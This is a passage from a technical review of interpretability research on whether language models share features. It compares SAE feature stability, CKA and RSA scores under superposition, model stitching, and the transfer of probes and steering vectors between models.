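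Similar decoder vectors don't guarantee this agreement. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular ones and always fire together. For example, one feature could add a direction in legal texts and another could add the same direction in recipes. The correlations of 0.90 are therefore strong evidence that the stable features are the same features, not just neighbours in a shared region.

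Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that a shared subspace explains stability. It is good evidence on that point, but it does not test Gerasimov and colleagues' main claim about unstable features, since the activation test covered only stable ones. Unstable features could occupy a shared subspace of 450 dimensions and still be far from their neighbours, because a space that large can hold many features that are far apart.

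The crowding result is evidence against small, crowded planes as the usual source of instability. Twenty evenly spaced features in a plane would have an average cosine of about 0.53 with their ten nearest neighbours. That is heavy crowding, and heavily crowded features in real SAEs tend to be stable.

### One correct set of features, or several?

These results leave open whether a model has one correct set of features that SAEs only partly find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it may. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some activations.

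Their theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

The GPT-2 results are consistent with this. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share fell only slightly, from 44.7% to 43.2%, so the number of stable features rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. A wider SAE can find many more stable features even if it also has more unstable ones.

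But the proof assumes that small combinations of features never cancel out. This excludes the problematic case here, such as three equally strong features at 120° in a plane, which add up to zero. Song and colleagues use a related condition to argue that TopK SAEs can be consistent, and it fails in the same way. The theorems show that the features are unique if they don't crowd into a few dimensions, but they don't establish how often real features crowd together this way.

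Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts have no single correct set of directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, activations for temperatures, ages and colours lie along curves or surfaces. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few directions that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small piece of it. SAEs trained from two different seeds may divide the same curve at different places, and both divisions can be equally good.

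This is a natural explanation for concepts that vary continuously, but it doesn't obviously fit GPT-2's unstable features, which mostly respond to fragments of words. It also has trouble explaining why ReLU SAEs, unlike TopK SAEs, have almost no unstable features, since the shapes in GPT-2 are the same whichever SAE one trains. The geometry may allow several solutions, but whether different seeds reach the same one seems to depend on the training method.

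### What follows for comparing models

All these experiments compare SAEs trained on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues can project one SAE's features onto another's subspace because both use the same coordinates. Comparing Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m this way would first require a map from one model's activation space to the other's, and a flexible enough map could itself create much of the agreement.

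Finding the same subspace in two SAEs is also weaker evidence than analogous feature universality requires. One SAE might cover a plane with three evenly spaced features and another might cover it with five. Neighboring features would be 120° apart in the first and 72° apart in the second, so no pairing could make the two arrangements match. RSA on decoder vectors could then be low even for two SAEs trained on the same model. The modest scores that Lan and colleagues found between seeds of Pythia-70m are compatible with this.

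Seed effects may also help explain why the middle layers of different models look most alike. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from two different seeds share fewer features in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Similarity scores between models could therefore be low in early layers partly because the SAEs there are less reproducible.

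Seeds also aren't always independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. If two models have the same width, like Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, their SAEs may have started from the same directions, which could make their learned features more similar. The studies of seeds also mostly trained every SAE on the same text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match.

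One practical improvement would be to remove features that are unlikely to recur before pairing the rest across models. Lim and colleagues can predict which features these are from a single SAE by combining crowding with five other statistics that take little compute. Their classifier, trained on Pythia-70m, worked almost as well on Pythia-160m as one trained on that model's own features. Filtering both SAEs this way would leave fewer features without a real partner, but the resulting score would describe only the reproducible part of each feature space.

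## Whether SAE features agree more than raw activations do

Two models might have the same features but quite different activations. When a model has more features than dimensions, the features' directions must overlap, and these overlaps can differ between models. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how much these differences lower the usual similarity scores. They argue that, to find out which features two systems share, researchers should compare features recovered by SAEs rather than raw activations.

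### How overlapping directions lower the score

Liu and colleagues assume that an activation is y = Az. The vector z lists the strengths of n features, and A has one column of m numbers for each feature's direction, with m smaller than n. Both models have the same z for the same input but different matrices, A₁ and A₂. The strengths have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. The rows being compared are inputs, and RSA here correlates inner products instead of distances. The score then follows in five steps:

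1. The inner product of a model's activations for inputs i and j is zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA is the Gram matrix of its feature directions.
2. These inner products average zero over many pairs of inputs, so their covariance between the two models is the average of (zᵢᵀG₁zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG₂zᵢ).
3. Averaged over inputs, zⱼzⱼᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves zᵢᵀG₁G₂zᵢ.
4. Averaging over zᵢ as well leaves the sum of the diagonal of G₁G₂, which equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices.
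5. The same steps give each model's variance as the sum of its squared Gram entries.

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances gives

RSA ≈ Σ (G₁)ₖₗ(G₂)ₖₗ / √(Σ (G₁)ₖₗ² × Σ (G₂)ₖₗ²)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices. Linear CKA also counts each input's product with itself, but the effect of these extra terms vanishes as the number of inputs grows, so CKA tends to the same value. If one model's directions are a rotation of the other's, the Gram matrices are equal and the score is 1.

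Suppose instead that the two encodings are unrelated, and every entry of A₁ and A₂ is an independent Gaussian random number with variance 1. The expected numerator is m²n, and the expected sum of squares for each model is mn(m + n + 1), so the score is about

m/(m + n + 1)

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, two models with identical features score 100/1,101, or about 0.09. This score comes entirely from the diagonals, where each feature is compared with itself. The overlaps between different features are unrelated in the two models, so on average they add nothing to the numerator, but they make up most of the denominator.

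A linear regression from one model's activations to the other's allows for stretching, but it would still explain only about m/n of the variance, or 10% here. Each model keeps 100 of the 1,000 dimensions in which the features vary, and two random choices of 100 have little in common. CCA has the same problem, with a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.1.

The features may still be recoverable. According to compressed sensing theory, one can recover n features from m dimensions if only k features are active at a time and m is larger than roughly k ln(n/k). With 10 of 1,000 features active, this threshold is about 46, so 100 dimensions could be enough, though the exact threshold may differ by a constant factor. Liu and colleagues simulated 200 pairs of random encodings for each setting, with 2 to 64 active features, and the scores closely matched their formulas.

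A low CKA score can also have causes other than superposition. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations in which a linear map predicts one perfectly from the other while CKA tends to zero. This can happen when two models share the same two directions, but the first is scaled up 100 times in one model and the second is scaled up 100 times in the other.

The assumption of equal variances also matters a great deal. If the variances differ, each entry in the Gram matrix is weighted by the product of the two features' variances. In the example with 1,000 features, if every direction has the same length and one feature has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the expected score rises from 0.09 to about 0.48, although that feature accounts for only 9% of the total variance. Real features differ widely in how often and how strongly they fire, so while the formula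 shows that superposition can hide shared features, it does not show how large this effect is in a real model.

### When sharing fewer features scores higher

Liu and colleagues also simulated models that share only some of their features. Each model had 1,000 features, and the shared fraction u ranged from 0.7 to 1. For random encodings in m₁ and m₂ dimensions, the expected score is approximately

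u × √(m₁/(m₁ + 1,001) × m₂/(m₂ + 1,001))

The score therefore depends on compression as well as on u. If 50 features are active at a time, the recovery threshold is about 150 dimensions. A model with 449 dimensions and one with 150 that share all their features score about 0.20. Two models with 449 dimensions each score higher, about 0.22, even though they share only 70% of their features.

This is a problem for comparisons across model sizes. Liu and colleagues have suggested that the effect may help explain why larger models tend to look more alike, since they have more dimensions and compress their features less. The effect remains with unlimited data, so the calibration that Gröger and colleagues proposed would not remove it. But the explanation works only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. If a model twice as wide also has twice as many features,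 the ratio of features to dimensions stays the same, and so does the expected score.

### Recovering features from artificial data

Random encodings don't provide a practical method for recovering the features, and they are a worst case, since trained models might learn related encodings. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained encodings. They generated 1,024 artificial features, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and trained a network to compress them to m numbers and then recover them. They call the network a supervised SAE because training compares its output with the true features. They repeated the training with 50 random seeds.

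The compressed activations of two such networks became less similar as m shrank, but the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly (R² near 1) until m fell below the recovery threshold. Accurate prediction was almost guaranteed once the recovery worked, because the other network's activations are a linear function of the true features. The experiment also shows that a simple trained encoder can recover the true features, and that training doesn't lead two networks to the same encoding.

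An ordinary SAE has to find the features from the activations alone. When Liu and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the artificial data, they recovered only part of the lost similarity, even though they gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, neither of which is known for a real language model.

### The test on DINO and CLIP

For real networks, Liu and colleagues compared layers of two image models, DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They ran 50,000 ImageNet images through both, using 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each of 630 pairs of layers, they trained two TopK SAEs with 64 active features. Linear regression predicted one layer from the other better when it used the SAEs' sparse codes than when it used raw activations.

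Liu and colleagues interpret this as consistent with superposition, but the SAEs had an advantage over the raw activations. Each pair of SAEs was trained jointly on the sum of four errors, two from rebuilding each layer from its own code and two from rebuilding each layer from the other layer's code. The second two errors train the SAEs to make the layers predict each other, which is close to what the test measures. Testing on new images rules out memorisation but doesn't remove this advantage, because the raw activations had no such training.

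The sparse code also has twice as many entries as the raw activation, so the regression has twice as many numbers to work with. And the encoder is nonlinear, so it can capture relations that no linear map of the raw activations could. A comparison with a separately trained SAE of the same size, or a random one, would show how much of the gain comes from these differences.

Many of the 630 pairs may compare two parts of the same model. Liu and colleagues used two kinds of output from CLIP's layers and one from DINO's, and 36 outputs would form 630 pairs. If both models have 12 layers, CLIP supplies 24 of those outputs, and 342 of the pairs are within a single model. The result would then be weaker evidence of agreement between different models than it first appears.

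#### What joint training does

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested this kind of joint loss on three image models, including a version of DINO. They measured translation, meaning how well one model's code rebuilds the other's activations, separately from concept consistency, meaning whether the same entry of the code represents the same concept in both models. Each score combines several tests:

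| Training loss | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild each model from its own code | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Also rebuild each model from the other's code | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Rebuild from own code and make the codes equal | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All of these | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Adding the loss in the second row, the kind Liu and colleagues used, raised the variance explained across models from 0% to 46.6%. The separately trained SAEs could have scored 0% even if they had the same features, because they list their features in arbitrary order and this test fits no map between the lists. A regression like the one in the DINO and CLIP test could have matched the features. But the low concept consistency in the second row shows that two codes can predict each other's models well even if their individual features don't correspond.

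#### SAEs trained separately

Longon, Klindt and Khosla, who also worked on the DINO and CLIP test, had earlier run a test without joint training (*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, 2025). They trained two copies each of a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, both image classifiers, from different seeds, and trained a separate SAE on each copy.

The first comparison used soft matching, which pairs individual units to maximize their average correlation and can divide a unit among several partners. Mixing features lowers this score. If a neuron mixes three features equally, its correlation with a unit for just one of them is at most 1/√3, about 0.58. Replacing neurons with SAE features raised the score in both of the transformer's layers and in the ResNet's late layer, but lowered it in the ResNet's middle layer.

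The increases are not clear evidence of superposition, because a rotation alone also mixes features across neurons. Regression is a better test because a rotation doesn't affect it. SAE features from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But when Longon and colleagues used SAE features for both networks, the score was lower than with raw neurons in both classifiers. They suggest that the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs add up and that the extra dimensions make the regression harder.

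In the closest test with separately trained SAEs, the two sets of SAE features agreed less than the raw activations did on the same kind of measure. This makes it more likely that joint training produced some of the gain for DINO and CLIP. SAE features still seem useful when only one side of a comparison uses them. The ResNet's SAE features predicted activity in the human visual cortex 13.9% better than its neurons did, and the transformer's predicted it 3.5% better, although the SAEs had never been trained on brain data.

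The abstract of the June 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' paper also mentions SAEs of language models, but the experiments and the limitations section cover only vision models. The paper therefore gives no evidence that SAE features of language models agree more than their raw activations do.

### The same Gram matrices in SAE decoders

Liu and colleagues' formula is also useful for comparing decoder matrices. An SAE's decoder vectors estimate the columns of A, so their inner products estimate the entries of G. When Lan and colleagues compute RSA on paired decoder vectors, they compare the same two Gram matrices without needing any input. For unit vectors, ranking distances is the same as ranking the entries of G in reverse.

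However, RSA leaves out the diagonal. In the earlier example, two models with identical features but unrelated encodings would score 0.09 on raw activations and about 0 on their decoder vectors. If the off-diagonal entries correlated at 0.2 instead of about 0, the raw score would be about 0.27.

Two models could therefore have the same features but arrange them in unrelated ways. The activations of matching features would then correlate perfectly, but analogous feature universality would be false. The RSA scores near 0.2 for Gemma suggest a milder mismatch, in which many features have close matches in the other model but the angles between features agree only weakly.

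I think the scores understate how much geometry the models share, because directions found without SAEs agree much better. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each of 1,456 words, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They did this for 23 language models from five families and compared the models' tables of cosines between word directions using unbiased CKA, which also ignores the diagonal. Models from different families scored 0.50 on average at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

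*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used a rank correlation between tables of cosines, a measure closer to Lan and colleagues' RSA. For directions representing 21 emotions, the scores between five instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the SAE features for emotions in the two Pythia models. With only 21 emotions, a shared split between pleasant and unpleasant ones could account for much of the agreement, so the higher scores don't show that the models match in the finer relations between emotions.

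A model and its tuned version offer a simpler comparison. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the cosine similarities between token embeddings in Llama 3 models have a correlation of nearly 1 with those in their instruction-tuned versions. The SAE features of Gemma-1-2B and its tuned version scored only 0.25 on RSA. The two results come from different models and layers, but fine-tuning seems to barely change how token embeddings are arranged, so the low RSA score more likely comes from differences between the SAEs.

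Words are also easier to compare than SAE features, because they don't have to be paired by their activations. CKA gives more weight to large cosines than a rank correlation does. The high scores for words and the low scores for SAE features could both be right if models agree on the strong relations between common concepts but arrange thousands of narrow features differently.

Murphy and Brostow found that raw activations also agree well. They averaged each model's activations over texts ending in the same word and made a table of the cosines between these averages. The tables had a CKA of 0.76 between model families. A score that high is hard to reconcile with models encoding equally strong features in unrelated ways. Either language models share more of their geometry than the random encodings do, or a few strong features dominate the score.

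### Nearest neighbours in sparse codes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested a wider range of models to see whether sparse features agree more than raw activations do. They trained each SAE separately. They used 24 models with up to 4 billion parameters, including six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Six of the 24 process both images and text and provided two representations each, for a total of 30. The data were captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. For language models, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all tokens of a caption.

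Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active per input for text models, 64 for models that handle both images and text, and 128 for image models. Bangachev and colleagues removed features that fired on more than 10% of inputs or fewer than 0.001%. They then drew ten random samples of 1,000 inputs and counted how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models shared.

For most of the 435 pairs of representations, the neighbours matched more closely when computed from sparse codes than from the original embeddings. The gain was largest between image models and text models. Using sparse codes also largely removed a known anomaly, in which masked autoencoders, a type of image model, were unusually dissimilar to other models. Results were similar on two other datasets and with SAEs that had 8,192 features.

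Some pairs of image representations, however, agreed slightly less after the change. The gain between language models was small because their neighbours already agreed very well. The test therefore provides the least evidence about comparisons between language models, which are the kind Lan and colleagues make.

Centering may explain part of the gain. The SAEs subtract a vector that starts as the average embedding, while the original embeddings seem not to have been centered. In a separate experiment, Bangachev and colleagues found that centering alone raised agreement for nearly all pairs of models. A fairer test would compare sparse codes with centered embeddings. The small samples could matter too, since Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour overlap drops on larger datasets.

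Another test paired the SAE features of two models one-to-one so that their activations overlapped as much as possible. The overlap was thousands of standard deviations higher than with shuffled inputs. This rules out chance but doesn't show that the features are strongly related.

#### Ten neighbours and a hundred

Bangachev and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model much like Liu and colleagues'. In the original embeddings, the similarity of two inputs is zᵢᵀGzⱼ, which depends on the features they share and, through G, on the angles between different features. In sparse codes, the similarity is zᵢᵀzⱼ, which depends only on shared features. If models agree on which features an input has but arrange those features differently, removing G should make the models' neighbours agree more.

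They also prove that an input's closest neighbours depend mainly on shared features if the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. The proof requires the largest cosine between any two directions, multiplied by the number of active features, to be at most 1. For 16,384 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.13, so with 32 active features the product is about 4. The researchers support their assumption with the average size of the cosines, which is much smaller than the largest. Their theorem may describe the right mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee the result for SAEs like these.

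When Bangachev and colleagues counted 100 neighbours instead of 10, sparse codes consistently agreed less than the original embeddings. They take this as a sign that models agree only on local structure, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of the sample. However, the original embeddings did better at this larger scale, so local agreement can't be the whole explanation.

Sparse codes may contain too little information about distant neighbours. If all features were equally common, two captions with 32 active features each would share only 0.06 features on average, and most pairs would have a similarity of exactly zero. A caption about a cat and one about a dog might share no features, even though their original embeddings would be fairly close because the features for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions. Removing the features that fire on more than 10% of inputs also discards broad distinctions,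 such as whether a photograph was taken indoors.

If the angles between features explain why the original embeddings agree more than SAE features at 100 neighbours, then models must share some of those angles. Computing neighbours from the SAEs' reconstructed activations would test this, because reconstruction keeps the same features but restores the angles between them. If agreement at 100 neighbours rose again, that would mean the models share some of these angles as well as the features.

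## Whether features and steering directions carry over between models

Lan and colleagues suggest that if two models have similar feature spaces, a steering vector found in one could work in the other. Researchers can test this by moving the vector to the second model and observing that model's behaviour, but they can't tell from a similarity score whether the vector works. Some researchers have fitted maps between pairs of models, and others have trained one dictionary of features for several models at once.

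### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained map. If the combined network performs well, the second network can evidently use what the first one computed. *Model Stitching* traces the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015).

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied it to pairs of language models from the same family. Their maps are affine, meaning that they multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector:

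h ↦ Ph + q

For each pair, they chose a layer in the smaller model and the layer in the larger one whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with it. They ran the same web text through both models and trained two maps together, one in each direction. Training minimised the squared error of the mapped activations, plus the error after mapping there and back. The table shows the loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better:

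| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small stitched into large | Large stitched into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched GPT-2 models perform close to the originals, as Chen and colleagues say, but that description is generous for Gemma. When the 2B model's early layers feed the 9B model's late layers, the stitched model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the 2B model alone gives it.

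Mapping a small model's activations into a larger model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This isn't evidence that the models are alike, because almost any linear map from 512 dimensions into 768 can be undone, and the two maps were trained to undo each other.

### SAEs and probes after transfer

The two maps turn a small model's SAE into one for the large model. One map takes the large model's activation down to the small model's space, the SAE reconstructs it there, and the other map takes the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single new SAE with encoder matrix WP↓ and decoder matrix P↑D, so each decoder vector d becomes P↑d.

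The transferred SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, leaving 39% to 52% of the variance unexplained in the large models, compared with 11% to 21% for the original SAEs in the small models. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of dimensions, since the transferred decoder vectors can span at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions. But mapping Pythia-160m's activations down to 512 dimensions and back without an SAE raises the loss by only 0.15, compared with 2.16 for the transferred SAE. Most of the increase must therefore come from the SAE's errors on the mapped activations.

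A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Continuing to train one on Pythia-160m reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than starting from random weights. This comparison includes the compute for the stitch, about 1% of a full training run, but not the compute for the small model's SAE.

Probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, transferred better. On average over eight tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m's activations and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160m. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features also beat random features on most tasks, but not on recognising programming languages or natural languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features fixed this, so the features contained the information but the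 original probe decoded it incorrectly.

Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of features in GPT-2 transferred. They had another model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and called a feature structural if it was active in every version. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while content features tended to transfer either well or badly.

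### Steering vectors after transfer

A steering vector needs only the matrix P. If v is added to an activation h, the mapped activation changes by

P(h + v) + q − (Ph + q) = Pv

so the constant q cancels. Chen and colleagues tested vectors that switch a model's answers from English to another language. They computed each vector from translated speeches in the European Parliament, and counted how many of 163 English prompts produced an answer in the target language. Some results were:

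| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, mapped from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, mapped from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Over all 20 languages, the 2B model's own vectors worked on 54% of prompts and the mapped ones on 29%. For the 9B model, the averages were 32% and 22%, but this gap is misleadingly small because the model's own vectors almost completely failed for nine languages. These languages are consecutive when sorted by code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), and the 2B model's own vectors worked for all nine, so the failures look more like a fault in the experiment than a property of the languages. On the other eleven languages, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 54% and the mapped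 ones 18%.

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the map. A map can only learn directions that vary in its training text, and text that is mostly English contains little Hungarian. Fitting the map on multilingual text would show whether the weaker transfer comes from the map or from differences in how the models represent rarer languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well between the instruction-tuned Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the text used to fit the map lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

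*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* moves steering vectors between models using a map fitted to the vectors that models use to score each output token, instead of to activations. In most cases, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model.

*VERS* (2026) tested the largest models so far. A direction found in Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The researchers also mapped larger models' activations into a tool that explains the small model's activations and rebuilds them from the explanations. The tool recovered only 33% to 39% of the variance for the larger models, compared with 63% for the small one. A single direction can evidently still work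 in another model even when the map between the models loses much of the other information.

In both studies, researchers set the steering strength separately for each model. Their results therefore show that directions transfer, but not whether the same strength would work across models.

### Why a linear map might exist

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. Suppose that models trained on the same text use the same features with the same strengths, so that each input has a vector u in a large universal space. Each model keeps a smaller linear image of it:

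h₁ = P₁u + b₁ and h₂ = P₂u + b₂

Bello and colleagues then recover u from h₁ and project it into the second model, which gives a single affine map from h₁ to h₂. They report that steering vectors still work after being mapped this way. For example, a vector mapped from Gemma-2-2B made Gemma-2-9B write about dogs.

The derivation has a gap because P₁ discards dimensions, so u can't be fully recovered. The map is exact only if the second model also discards everything the first does. The random encodings that Liu and colleagues studied don't meet this condition, even though their features are identical. A map that works well is therefore evidence that two models keep many of the same dimensions, but not that the angles between their features agree, because the map can stretch the space.

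Bello and colleagues also report that the decoder matrices of the two Gemma models' SAEs are roughly linearly related, because a linear fit between them has a lower error than one between random matrices. But the fit assumes that the two SAEs list their features in the same order, which they generally don't. The lower error could instead come from an average direction shared by all the features in each SAE.

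### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train a single set of features for several models, rather than matching features after training. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn one dictionary from several sets of activations, and researchers mostly use them to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to three image models trained in different ways. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder computes the feature strengths, and each model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's activations from them. The more models shared a feature, the more important it tended to be. Joint training also found shared features that separately trained SAEs had missed.

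Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for language models from four families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models have different tokenizers, and one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method therefore cuts the text into short windows that cover the same characters in every model, and uses the activation at the end of each window. Training then works as follows:

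1. Each model's own encoder computes strengths for 32,768 shared features.
2. The method scales each model's list of strengths to length 1, adds the lists, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals active for all four models. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model picks the 128 features alone.
3. Each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation, both from its own strengths and from those of every other model.

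Because of the random choice in step 2, the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Used this way, it explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately for each model. This is a small drop, although it increases the unexplained variance by about a sixth. A universal SAE trained on the same data explained 76.0%.

All four models use 10,776 of the 32,768 features on at least 0.1% of tokens. These are a third of the dictionary, but 79% of the features that any model uses that often. Two or three models use another 1,650 at that rate, and only one model uses each of a further 1,144. Most of the remaining features fall below the threshold in every model. On a typical token, each model independently selects 128 features, and 59 of them are the same in all four.

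#### Agreement that comes from joint training

Part of this agreement comes from the training itself, because step 3 rewards a shared dictionary for dividing a subspace into the same directions across models. Nothing makes separately trained SAEs do this.

Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for rebuilding other models' activations in a smaller training run. This barely changed how well each model rebuilt its own activations, but the median correlation between models' feature strengths fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Many dictionaries are about equally good for each model, and joint training selects one that gives correlated feature strengths across models.

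Joint training can correct a flaw in separate training. The median correlation between shared features was 0.79 when features were selected separately for each model, while the best matches between separately trained SAEs of different models reached 0.44. Two SAEs of the same Qwen3 model, trained from different seeds, reached only 0.77, so much of the disagreement between separate SAEs comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

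Joint training can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose only Gemma has a feature for sarcasm. Joint training would still train Llama's encoder to predict that feature from any relevant information in Llama's activations, even if Llama doesn't use that information.

Ognev and colleagues respond mainly by freezing the shared features and attaching a new model, training only its encoder and decoder. They left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. On average, the shared features explained 98% as much of the left-out model's variance as its own SAE did. This shows that the features aren't specific to the models used to form the dictionary. But the new encoder is still trained on features learned from the other models, so training still pushes the new model to agree with them. A stricter control would be to attach a model with random weights and measure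 how much agreement the same training produces.

The comparison of decoder vectors provides the most direct evidence on analogous feature universality. Among features that all four models use, RSA is 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs, and SVCCA is 0.34, compared with 0.17. Each feature has the same number in every model, so pairing errors can't explain the low scores. Models from different families can share a usable list of features even when the angles between those features are only loosely similar across models.

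The features also have related effects. Ognev and colleagues steered all four models with 12 shared features, using each model's own decoder vector. Steering at a moderate strength raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random features changed it by at most 4 points. Some features for broad topics worked in every model, but features that detect single tokens, such as month names, never did. The effects still differed considerably between models. When the researchers added the same feature to two models, only 19% of the 30 tokens it promoted most were the same, although this undercounts matches between words in different languages.

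### Similar activations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models can represent a problem similarly and still reason about it differently. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from 8 families, and mostly compared 14 of them using linear CKA on the last token of each question. Their main findings are:

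- CKA averages 0.875 in the layers before a probe can tell whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.
- Models are more similar on questions that most of them get wrong (0.897) than on those that most get right (0.830).
- A probe trained to predict one model's correctness is 66% accurate on other models, but removing the directions it uses changes only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

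The first result would limit transfer to findings about early layers. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The gap may depend heavily on where they separate early layers from late ones in each model.

The second result also depends on the mix of questions. In mathematics, the pattern reverses, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Giving the four subjects equal weight reduces the difference from 0.067 overall to about 0.02. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has fewer correct methods, which would make successful models more alike, but they acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

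The probe is only about 3 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. A direction that tracks how difficult a question looks could predict correctness without carrying information about the answer. Removing such a direction should leave most answers unchanged, whether or not the models reason alike.

In their baseline, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models can't answer the questions, so high CKA alone is not evidence of shared reasoning. Pairs of models that gave different answers also scored slightly higher than pairs that gave the same answer (0.951 versus 0.906). *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* also reports that, in models trained on an artificial language, similar representations did not always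 come with similar predictions. Both findings fit the mixed results that Ding and colleagues got when they tested similarity measures against behaviour.

### Stitching as a check on CKA

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error of a stitched model. But models can also stitch well when their CKA is low, as the stretched examples in *Contravariance Theory* show, so low CKA is a poor reason to rule out transfer.

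Two networks can be stitched together successfully even if they have learned nothing in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched a network trained only on patches of colour into one trained to classify greyscale handwritten digits. They trained the map between the networks to assign each of the ten colours to one of the ten digits, and the combined network was 100% accurate. Ten clusters of random noise also worked. The map only has to move each cluster to a place that the second network classifies as the right digit.

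This objection applies mainly to maps trained for accuracy on a task. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the second model's activations on ordinary text, which is much harder to do with a few clusters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* warns that matching activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore. It proposes a test that also checks which inputs the first network can't tell apart. The researchers start from noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real image, then fit the map on such inputs. If the second network relies on details the first one ignores, the map works poorly on real images.

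### What needs a linear map and what needs similar geometry

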